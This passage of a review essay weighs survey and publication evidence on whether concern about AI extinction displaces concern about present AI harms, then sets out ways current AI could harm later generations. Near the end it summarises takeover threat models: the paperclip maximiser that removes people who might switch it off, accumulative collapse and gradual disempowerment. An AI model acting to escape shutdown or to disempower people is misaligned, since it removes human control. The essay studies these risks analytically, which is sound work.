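The percentages are the shares of participants who found extinction uniquely bad. Without a reminder, most people seem to have been thinking about the deaths. Two other versions of the question support this reading. Among British participants, the share was 44% when the victims were zebras and 47% when the catastrophe made people sterile without killing them. The zebra result held up in the American sample, but the sterility result was weaker there and could have been due to chance.

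Public fear of extinction from AI may therefore be mostly fear for people alive now. The reminder had a large effect, so some of the neglect may come from not thinking about the long term. However, participants also read in the reminder that extinction would leave "no future for humanity", and some may have taken this as a hint about the expected answer. Half of the British participants and about 60% of the Americans still gave the other answer.

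The researchers also questioned 71 people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. Of those who saw the version without further information, 86% found extinction uniquely bad. This view may have led them to the cause, or they may have learned it from others who worked on the problem.

### Why greater concern may not change priorities

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) tested whether such beliefs affect what people want society to do. When they asked Americans about extinction alone, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another group ranked eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The surveys of AI researchers showed a similar gap between how respondents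 rated a danger and where they ranked it.

The median American participant put the chance of extinction from any cause this century at 5%, but thought it would have to reach 30% to become the top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to lower that threshold. They asked some of 1,000 Americans how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Comparing the city with the whole world reduced the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants prioritized preventing extinction over healthcare, education and other issues about as much as the control group did. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a danger's probability by its size also didn't change participants' priorities.

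*Intertemporal Empathy Decline* reported four experiments with 4,698 participants, which found that people felt less empathy for someone suffering in the future than for someone suffering now, even when they expected the pain to be the same. Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future, with some letters written as if by the parent's own child. The letters increased empathic concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to an environmental charity.

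These results are a reason to doubt that simply explaining generational risk to organisations would lead them to give it more attention. However, a short online session is a weak test of what might change someone's priorities over several years.

### Do people underestimate how much others care?

Conditional cooperators act on what they expect of others, so they may do too little if they wrongly think others don't care. Psychologists call this kind of mistake pluralistic ignorance. *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations* (Fiore Law, Young and Syropoulos, 2025) looked for it in two online surveys of about 500 American adults each. The samples roughly matched the population in age, gender, race and political affiliation.

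Participants in one group placed the present generation and each of the next 50 inside or outside their own circle of moral concern (a generation meant the people born in a 25-year period). They also said how many future generations society and the government should consider when making decisions. The other group guessed how the average American would answer.

| Question | Actual average | Average guess | Effect size (d) |
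|---|---|---|---|
| Generations until moral concern falls to zero | 28 | 21 | 0.35 |
| Generations to consider in collective decisions | 17 | 13 | 0.25 |
| Generations the government should consider | 16 | 13 | 0.24 |

The effect size d is the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium, so Fiore Law and colleagues exaggerate when they use the word "drastically" to describe the underestimate. Their statistical test treated the first group's averages as exact, although they came from a sample. All three gaps are still larger than chance would easily explain after allowing for that error. The gap in moral concern may be partly due to the format, because one group sorted 51 generations and the other guessed a single number.

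Even the lowest guess, thirteen generations, is 325 years. If Americans think their fellow citizens want the government to look that far ahead, a mistaken belief about others can't easily explain why organisations ignore a harm expected in 2055. The surveys measured how far ahead people's concern extends, but not how much they would give up for future generations.

*Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations* (Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues, 2025) reports eight studies with 6,464 participants. The studies found that people in both main parties supported policies and institutions to protect future generations, but that participants underestimated this support. Correcting their estimates increased their own support, while attempts to raise concern for future generations directly had modest and mixed effects. Hauser describes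 a similar result from an American study of climate change. Participants thought that 51% of the others were willing to fight it, when 62% were, and learning the true figures increased their donations to a climate charity.

Such mistakes may persist because people stay silent. In The Conversation, the researchers behind the two surveys note that people rarely voice concern for future generations in everyday conversation, the media or politics. Anyone who judges by what others say will conclude that few people care, and may keep quiet too. Fiore Law, Gittle and colleagues suggest that people may also see a government doing little for the future and assume that the public doesn't want more.

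### From players to organisations

In the goods game, as in the problem organisations face, the people who pay for prevention can't collect anything from those who benefit. The game also shows how a minority can defeat a majority's good intentions. AI developers whose pledges to pause depend on their competitors resemble conditional cooperators. An agreement that left out two major developers might fail as the partial vote did, even if everyone else kept to it.

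But the players were individuals deciding about small amounts of their own money. They received 50 cents for taking part and could earn up to a dollar more. Other studies have found similar generosity in laboratory games with stakes about ten times as high, but delaying a product would cost a company far more. A chief executive also answers to shareholders, who may object to generosity at their expense.

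The game has no competition within a generation either. A player who takes 10 units doesn't help the others to take more, whereas a company that holds back a product may lose customers to its rivals. A vote among companies would protect later generations only if most of the companies wanted to protect them. The 68% of players who cooperated came from an online labour market, and there is no reason to expect the same share of company boards to cooperate.

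Each "generation" in the game also made its choice in minutes, and its successors were strangers. Real generations overlap, and many of the people who will live with today's decisions are the decision-makers' own children. Hauser and colleagues expect family ties to increase cooperation, and expect uncertainty and inequality to reduce it. Players knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows how much training a profession can hand over to software before it loses a skill. In a later experiment by Balmford, Marino and Hauser, voting sustained cooperation even when the tipping point was ambiguous.

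Hauser and colleagues also looked for this pattern outside the laboratory, across 128 countries. More democratic countries had more sustainable energy policies, even after the team controlled for income, corruption and several other factors. This is only a correlation, and the main index also measured energy security and affordability, which benefit people alive now. A separate score for limiting environmental damage was also higher in democracies.

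None of these studies tested whether members of organisations misjudge one another's views. Suppose nine people are drafting a company's AI principles and six of them worry about the loss of skills over several decades. If each of the six thinks the others would find the subject far-fetched, they will leave it out. A researcher could check this by asking members privately for their own views and then for their guesses about their colleagues' views. If the guesses were accurate, the omission would need another explanation, such as the company's incentives.

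## Whether attention to future AI harms displaces attention to present ones

Money spent preventing the dangers of future AI can't also go to people AI is harming now. Some critics of extinction warnings therefore think distant dangers already get too much attention. Ethics guidelines neglect the long term, but if these critics are right, correcting that could make present harms worse.

### The displacement claim

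In 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, as quoted in Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It added that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

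DAIR (2023) made a similar argument in its reply to the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause. It agreed with some of the proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but objected that the letter ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power.

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and Émile Torres go further in a paper summarised in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the ideals behind AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the people building AGI harm marginalised groups and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

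The most persuasive argument for the claim is that research funding and attention are limited, so people have to choose what to worry about, as the AI researcher Mark Riedl pointed out in 2023. Some of those who warn of extinction have made that choice openly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that machines much smarter than people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination, and Max Tegmark as saying that other issues will stop mattering once everyone is extinct. A funder who agreed with them would have a reason to move money away from research on discrimination.

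The claim that attention to future AI harms displaces attention to present ones combines at least three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that extinction warnings make the public worry less about present-day harms, the second is that they redirect money and research, and the third is that they change what governments do.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives reduce public concern about present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about its present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*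 so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

In the first experiment, in February 2024, 3,000 Americans rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, in May, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how much impact they would have. In June, 4,800 Americans rated capability, likelihood and impact. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating.

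| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present-day harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present-day harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
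| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present-day harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few chance results will look like real effects.

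The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, though the effect was clear only on the five-point scale. Concern about present-day harm mostly stayed the same or rose. The only result that supports the displacement claim is a 0.42-point fall in the perceived impact of present-day harm, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Based on its unadjusted p-value, the third experiment alone is hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale.

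In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present-day harms than existential ones, and that present-day harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is surprising if they were thinking of literal extinction, and it suggests that a ten-point scale leaves little room to distinguish extinction from unfair decisions.

In the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, Emma Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the displacement claim "simply is not true". The experiments support Hoes's more cautious claim better, because a participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, whereas time and money are limited. A parliamentary committee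 that spends its only free month on superintelligence can't spend it on welfare algorithms, and a foundation can award each grant only once.

The control group also saw no headlines, so a comparison with it shows the effect of adding a warning about extinction. A newspaper is more likely to print that warning in place of another story. Testing the effect of that substitution would require comparing people who read about existential risk with people who read about present-day harms. The experiment also can't show what years of such coverage might do, because participants read for only a few minutes.

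*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open the effects on agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

The limited evidence on public debate supports the same conclusion as the experiments. In the Swedish newspapers that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, most of the growth in articles about AI's risks after ChatGPT's release came from articles on short-term risk. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also found that attention to immediate concerns had not decreased, and in some cases had grown alongside discussion of existential risk.

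### Research papers on safety and ethics

If extinction warnings redirect research, the effect should be visible in what researchers publish. Silva and Oduro believe it is, and write that AI safety has overshadowed AI ethics through political and monetary influence. To study the change, they used a language model to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025.

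A paper counted as ethics if it was mainly about harms that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, and as safety if it was mainly about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 (0.5%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| Ethics papers | 318 (4.6%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |

Safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025, although the number of ethics papers had almost quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size. Silva and Oduro report that the ethics share "fell to 4.2%" at the machine-learning and language conferences, where most safety papers appear. It probably fell from a peak after 2020. About 40% of ethics papers in the early years appeared at specialist ethics conferences, so the share at the other conferences in 2020 was probably close to 3%.

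These counts rule out the simplest form of displacement, in which researchers abandon present-day harms as they take up future ones. Ethics might still have grown faster if safety had not become fashionable.

The safety papers are also a poor measure of attention to future catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of them, and much of that work improves products already on sale. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, or controlling AI that resists its operators. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) likewise found that safety research covers far more than existential risk.

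Silva and Oduro's more damaging finding is that only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. Just eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some of this follows from the definitions, because a paper on racial bias in a chatbot would normally count as ethics. So Silva and Oduro also looked at the wording of all 254 papers focused on race, whichever category they were in. Only three described the racial harm as a safety problem, although some of the others found that safety measures such as toxicity filters harm speakers of African American English.

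If safety research has taken resources from ethics, most of those resources have gone to studying how models behave, and little to studying the catastrophes that campaigners warn about. It would therefore be misleading to describe this as a shift from present victims to future generations.

The classification has weaknesses. The model read only titles and abstracts, and one of the two researchers settled the cases where a second model disagreed, agreeing with the study's labels in 73% of them. Errors of this size could easily change which field was slightly ahead in 2025, but not the growth of safety research from 34 papers to more than a thousand.

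Papers also indicate only roughly where money and staff go. A single total for safety grants, like the one Loi and colleagues cite, can't show whether safety funding displaces other work. A better test would be to follow the same foundations over several years and see whether their grants for work on discrimination, labour or privacy fell as their safety grants rose. It would also need to count new donors, because someone who gives only out of fear of extinction might otherwise have given nothing to AI research.

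### What companies' researchers study

The evidence for a shift away from present-day harms is stronger inside companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

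Company research increasingly focused on aligning and testing models before release. Attention to bias waned, and Strauss and colleagues say only academics now study it. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risky areas of use such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion or copyright. That figure is based on keyword searches, which may have missed papers that used other terms.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial pressure for AI companies' neglect of present harms, though it looks like displacement by future ones. Research on a product already on sale might reveal a fault that lowers sales, attracts regulators or helps someone who is suing the company, whereas aligning a model before release makes it easier to sell. Even a company unconcerned about human extinction would therefore have reason to study alignment and avoid studying how its chatbot harms teenagers.

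The universities did little better, with 6% of their papers on the same areas of use. Strauss and colleagues point out that only the companies have records of what users ask and how the systems respond. An academic who cares about addictive chatbots may still have no data to study. Opening those records to outside researchers would help whether or not concern about superintelligence declined.

### Two fields with few shared authors

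Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship on 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified researchers by how often their papers used words from a list of safety terms or a list of ethics terms, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same group.

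Contact between AI safety and AI ethics researchers depends on a few people. Of the shortest co-author chains linking each safety researcher to each ethics researcher, 58% pass through the best-connected 1% of authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection is fragile, because this share drops to zero when they remove the 100 best-connected authors in the whole network. But the same drop occurred in their comparison networks, where they randomly shuffled the field labels or the links. A network with a few very productive authors would be fragile in this way even if its members had no preference for co-authors from their own field.

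The 83.1% figure may also overstate the separation. Among the 4,564 authors on the map, all of whom had at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both lists. Many may have done so only in passing, but they knew at least something about the other field.

If few people move between the fields, safety probably didn't grow by recruiting ethicists. The two fields could still compete for conference places, grants and ministers' attention, so displacement remains possible. Roytburg and Miller treat the "distraction argument" as one of two tensions that keep the groups apart, without deciding whether it is correct. The other is engineers' complaint that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a system.

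### The EU's AI Act and the Bletchley summit

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) reports that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suggested that its real aim was to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act. The European Parliament was then about to vote on its position on the Act.

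Concern about future harms does not appear to have diverted the EU from present ones in the AI law it adopted in 2024. The law kept the 2021 draft's central idea of stricter rules for AI in areas such as hiring, education, policing and migration. It also banned some practices that the draft had allowed, including the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and most uses of AI to read emotions at work and in schools. To these it added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

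In this case, attention to advanced AI seems to have added rules without removing those on present-day harms. It's harder to say whether the rules on present-day harms would have been stronger without that attention. The final Act left exceptions for police use of live facial recognition, which rights groups had opposed, but governments had wanted those exceptions for security reasons unrelated to superintelligence. A law can also achieve less than expected if its duties start late or nobody enforces them.

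The AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 is stronger evidence for the displacement claim. Its declaration, signed by 28 countries and the EU, said that fairness, bias and privacy needed to be addressed, but its agenda for further work was about the risks of frontier models and left those problems out.

A summit about frontier AI takes attention from present-day harms only if the same ministers would otherwise have met to discuss those harms. Swoboda and colleagues break down the political argument, asking separately whether talk of existential risk caused politicians to focus on future developments and whether such a focus would distract them from current harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported.

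Present-day harms could also get less attention in company safety frameworks. Most of the frameworks that Silva and Oduro discuss have no threshold for racial discrimination, but the American chip designer NVIDIA covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" in its framework, and the Canadian developer Cohere includes discriminatory outcomes in its own. A framework can evidently cover both discrimination and catastrophe, so the other companies chose to leave discrimination out.

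### Company motives

Many arguments about displacement turn into arguments about sincerity. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the company heads who signed the extinction statement thought their current or next systems might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

Sætra and Danaher distinguish between evaluating a risk and examining the politics of risk. Evaluating a risk means asking how likely it is and how much damage it would do, while examining its politics means asking who gains when people talk about one danger and not another. Critics and defenders of extinction warnings often talk past each other because one side is evaluating the risk and the other is examining its politics.

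Sætra and Danaher recommend evaluating AI risks with the ordinary methods of corporate risk management, in which an organisation plots each risk by likelihood and impact. They tentatively place human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. The organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for example, might face both spills this year and a business model that can't survive in the long run, and it would make no sense for its directors to argue about which was the real problem.

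Even if every executive who signed the statement did so to impress investors, AI might still cause extinction, because the danger depends on what the systems do and not on why somebody mentioned them. An executive's sincere fear would not make extinction likely either. A company that keeps its data centres running may be afraid of falling behind a rival, or may expect the danger only from systems several generations away, so its conduct is weak evidence that it is lying about its concern.

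Motives still matter, partly because much of the case for a high probability of extinction rests on expert judgement, which deserves less trust when the expert benefits from being believed. They also matter to a legislator deciding what to prioritise in a session. As Sætra and Danaher explain, companies that want to avoid binding law need to look responsible enough to regulate themselves, and a public warning about the distant future is an easy way to do so. Bryson's charge would be much stronger with evidence, which the statement alone can't provide, that companies cite extinction in private meetings as a reason to weaken rules on discrimination.

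Some critics would reject the distinction itself. Silva and Oduro, who draw on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, argue that deciding which harms count as catastrophes means deciding whose lives count. AI's harms to Black people in healthcare, hiring and speech recognition accumulate over many separate decisions, and researchers classify them as bias. Researchers who chart risks by likelihood and impact can repeat this mistake if they score each unfair decision separately and never add them up. That is a good reason to measure cumulative harm, but not to stop measuring. Sætra and Danaher concede that choosing which risks to assess is partly political, and doubt that critics such as Gebru and Torres would agree to fill in a chart together.

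### Does concern about the present crowd out the long term?

Attention to present harms could also displace attention to future ones. In its headline, *Nature* asked people to stop discussing long-term risk so that they could discuss present harms. Sætra and Danaher note that anyone who thinks public attention is scarce might even conclude it is right to suppress some views about risk.

Price objects to this, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and he suggests this rate as a crude upper limit for a risk that threatens the whole species. Someone would need very good evidence to be sure that the danger from AI was below that limit, and he doubts that the editors of *Nature* had it. Price is hardly neutral, since he used to be academic director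 of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

His principle shows why nobody should dismiss the risk without good evidence, but it doesn't settle how much money the risk should get. It also has no bearing on whether work on present-day harms has reduced work on long-term ones.

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi could help show whether reading about present-day harms makes people less afraid of catastrophe, because one group read only headlines about those harms. Their article doesn't report an estimate of this effect. It concentrates on the effects of headlines about existential risk, which the study was designed to test.

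Publication data give little support to the reverse claim, that attention to present harms displaces attention to future ones. Safety research grew 38-fold at conferences where ethics papers were also multiplying. Research on catastrophe remained tiny, at 28 papers, but the rest of the growth in safety research went mostly to interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, and hardly any went to discrimination or privacy. Strauss and colleagues found that bias research at companies declined while alignment research grew, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true.

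Both claims also depend on safety and ethics competing mainly with each other. In 2025, the two together made up about 12% of accepted papers. Most of the rest had neither as their main subject, and a large share were about making AI work better. A conference or company that wanted to do more about future harms could take resources from that work instead of from ethics.

Talking about present-day harms might make people more willing to address later ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and communications groups, argue that stories about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They say that concern about AI rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They want to get people involved, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Also, a person who becomes worried about losing a job won't necessarily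 support work on superintelligence.

Some people who work on present-day harms reject the choice between addressing those harms and addressing future ones. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser, shared a statement on AI's harms signed by Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind. In doing so, she cited an AI policy working group's view that present-day harms and uncertain future hazards both need urgent attention, according to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

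The debate between AI ethics and AI safety researchers almost entirely omits the slow harms that today's AI could do to future generations, and few researchers in either field study them. Of the 4,226 ethics papers that Silva and Oduro identified, only 33 (less than 1%) were mainly about AI's environmental and wider societal impact. They define safety research as work on highly capable systems, so it would rarely include slow harms from ordinary software either.

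## How AI systems in use today could harm later generations

AI already in use could harm later generations in at least four ways. Predictions can help bring about the outcomes they predict, schools and employers can stop teaching skills, institutions can become unable to work without AI, and the energy and materials used for computing can have lasting effects. None of these requires AGI. Each begins with something observable, but the later steps are projections because AI in its present form has existed for less than a generation.

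### Predictions that help to make themselves true

Suppose a school authority uses software to decide where extra teaching will do the most good. Because the software was trained on past results, it gives low predictions for pupils in a poor district, and the authority sends fewer teachers there. Results fall, and once the software is retrained on them, its predictions fall further. The harm reaches the next generation if those pupils earn less as adults and raise their own children in the same district.

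Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, describes this kind of cycle and warns that a low error rate would not rule it out. The software might look accurate throughout, because the pupils do go on to get poor results. To detect the cycle, an inspector would have to follow the district for years and examine how the predictions had affected it.

The evidence is stronger for the start of the loop than for the rest. The World Economic Forum's *Why we must consider the intergenerational impacts of AI* cites American research in which schools were more likely to punish black pupils than white pupils for the same offence. Software trained on such records can learn the same pattern. The article also raises concerns about automated exam monitoring, since a digital record of a judgement can follow a person for life. It quotes Safiya Noble, a professor at the University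 of California, Los Angeles, as saying that the effects of digital surveillance may be "long-lasting and multigenerational". She is giving a warning rather than reporting a measured effect. Ahn's paper is conceptual and has no data on schools.

A simple model shows how much the loop could matter. All its numbers are invented. Two groups of pupils differ by 10 points on a test. Without the software, each generation inherits 80% of the previous generation's gap through differences in income, housing and schooling. With the software, the lower-scoring group also gets less teaching, which adds another 25% of the previous gap. The gap after n generations is:

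gap = 10 × (h + a)^n

Here h is the share inherited and a is the share the software adds, so each generation multiplies the gap by 0.80 without the software and by 1.05 with it.

| Generation | Gap without the software | Gap with the software |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 12.2 |

If a generation is 25 years, the table covers a century. The gap grows only if h and a add up to more than 100%, but the software does harm even when they don't. If children inherited only 50% of the gap, it would shrink to 3.2 points with the software and 0.6 without it. Both trends would look like steady progress, although the gap would end up five times as large with the software.

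The model assumes that both percentages stay the same for a century, which would require each new version of the software to repeat the mistake. But parents can complain, and a new government can change the budget. The model also treats the groups as fixed, though people move between districts and marry across groups.

If the authority dropped the software after two generations, the gap would fall to 7.1 points by the fourth, still 3 points more than if nobody had used it. The authority could also keep the software but reverse the rule and send extra teachers to the pupils with the lowest predictions. If this removed 25% of the previous generation's gap each time, 0.9 points would remain after four generations. The harm in this example therefore comes mostly from how the authority uses the predictions, and a more accurate program would not fix it.

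### Skills that nobody teaches any more

A profession can lose a skill without anyone deciding to give it up. Software takes over the routine cases, which beginners learn from, and employers then hire fewer beginners. The loss becomes noticeable only once experienced staff retire.

A shortage of experts can take a long time to become noticeable, and a long time to reverse. In a hypothetical profession of 10,000 people with 40-year careers, 250 people retire each year and 250 newly trained people replace them. If employers cut the intake to 50 a year, 5,000 experts will remain after 25 years, perhaps enough to avoid any alarm. After 40 years, 2,000 will remain.

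Experts also have to train new ones. In the original profession, one expert in eight supervised a trainee at any time, and training took five years. At the same rate, 2,000 experts train only 50 new ones a year, just enough to replace those who retire. Even if the share who teach doubled to one in four, the profession would need about 45 years to return to its old size, so a shortage caused by one generation would last through most of the next two.

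*The Generational Long View of AI*, an author's summary of an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, calls the loss of skills through reliance on AI "silent cognitive erosion". It considers what might happen if AI became "remarkably successful", since people have a reason to stay in practice when a system often fails. The skills at risk include the judgement needed to check AI.

Losing a skill becomes a generational harm if people still need it to check the software or to manage without it, and can't recover it in time. Not every loss is harmful; few people can navigate by the stars, for example, and most are no worse off.

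There is little evidence for this route to harm. Surveys show that many businesses use AI, but using it does not necessarily mean losing skills, and a good assistant may make a worker better at a job. *The Generational Long View of AI* describes its framework as heuristic and non-predictive. To counter the loss of skills, it proposes "cognitive sustainability", meaning the capacity of people and institutions to keep renewing their skills.

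### Institutions that depend on AI

Dependence on AI can develop through a series of sensible decisions. A welfare office, for example, might buy AI software to process claims, find that it works, and not replace the caseworkers who retire. Legislators then write more complicated benefit rules because the software can handle them, and the tax office connects its own system to the same records. After twenty years, turning off the software would stop payments to millions of people, and the office would have no staff or paper procedure for processing claims without it. Voters could still elect a government that promised to change the system, but that government might be unable to do so.

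Early technical choices can last a long time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's "gauge war", a dispute over how far apart the rails of a track should be. Parliament settled it with the Gauge Act of 1846, and most British trains still run on the gauge the Act set. Jedlička expects early decisions about AI to leave similar "foundational imprints". A developer's choice of training data, for example, might affect the behaviour of later models.

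That part is a projection, and something that lasts is not necessarily harmful. A long-standing common rail gauge, for example, lets trains travel across the country. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways civilisation could fail, also distinguishes dependence from loss of control. It defines surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A city depends completely on its water supply, but its residents can still replace the managers. For the welfare office, the equivalent test is whether a new government could change the rules within a few years, at a cost it could afford.

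### Energy and material costs

Data centres need electricity, water, metals and land. A gas-fired power station built to supply one today may still be running in the 2050s, and the carbon dioxide it emits will affect the climate for much longer. Mines and discarded equipment can leave waste that others must manage after the company responsible has closed.

*Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues, 2025) argues that meeting AI's demand for energy will place significant burdens on both current and future generations. It mentions the revival of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to supply Microsoft. Nuclear power emits little carbon, but its waste stays dangerous for many generations, so the decision to use it for AI also commits later generations to managing that waste.

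Their figures for future demand are much less reliable. In a thought experiment, they assume that 1.47 billion smartphones each send 60 AI requests a second at peak times, or about 88 billion requests a second in total. If each phone sent one request a minute, the total would be 3,600 times smaller. They also cite an estimate that an AI search could use, as an upper limit, about 1,000 times as much energy as an ordinary one. Neither number is enough to estimate how much environmental damage AI will leave behind, which would depend on how efficient the models become, where the electricity comes from and how long the equipment lasts. Ahn similarly argues that AI systems differ too much in their environmental effects to judge the harm without specific estimates.

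Crowcroft and colleagues also worry that if companies limit energy use by charging more for AI, families who can't pay may fall behind at school and at work, and their children may inherit the disadvantage. They therefore want access to AI to become a civil right that also protects later generations, delivered through a less centralised and more energy-aware network. Guaranteeing access conflicts with limiting energy use, because a government that guaranteed access to everyone would have to find the energy for it.

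### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

The four routes could make one another worse. A welfare office that has lost its caseworkers is less able to notice that its predictions are unfair, for example. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that harms of this ordinary kind could interact until they caused an existential catastrophe. She contrasts two hypotheses:

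- **Decisive risk:** A superintelligent system causes the catastrophe abruptly, through a large-scale event.
- **Accumulative risk:** Many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society, until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

The standard example of decisive risk is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires more and more resources to make them and gets rid of people because they might turn it off. Decisive risk has one cause, whose effects spread everywhere. Accumulative risk has many causes, each affecting particular parts of society, such as banks or elections, and the damage from one adds to the damage from another.

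Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society with less unemployment, fake content and surveillance might have survived the same attack. The scenario is a thought experiment, so its numbers aren't forecasts.

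The main objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic showed how fast a shock can spread, but the world economy recovered, whereas her hypothesis requires a permanent collapse.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it directs attention to warning signs that a simple scenario about a paperclip-making AI would miss. But she does not say where the critical thresholds lie, and she says researchers still need to build and test models of how the disruptions interact. Until they do, it will be hard to tell whether a society with many problems is approaching collapse.

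Permanence matters less for generational risk than for existential risk. At a RAND event, the researcher Jonathan Welburn said he did not think AI posed an existential risk, because humanity could ultimately recover. In his worst case, the owners of new technology would hold all the wealth and make all the decisions. That state would be temporary but could bring "generations of harm". Even if Kasirzadeh is wrong about irreversible collapse, people born before a recovery would still suffer.

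### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of control that needs neither a rebellious superintelligence nor a sudden collapse. They start from the idea that large social systems serve people partly because they need people. If AI replaces human work and thought, that need weakens in three areas:

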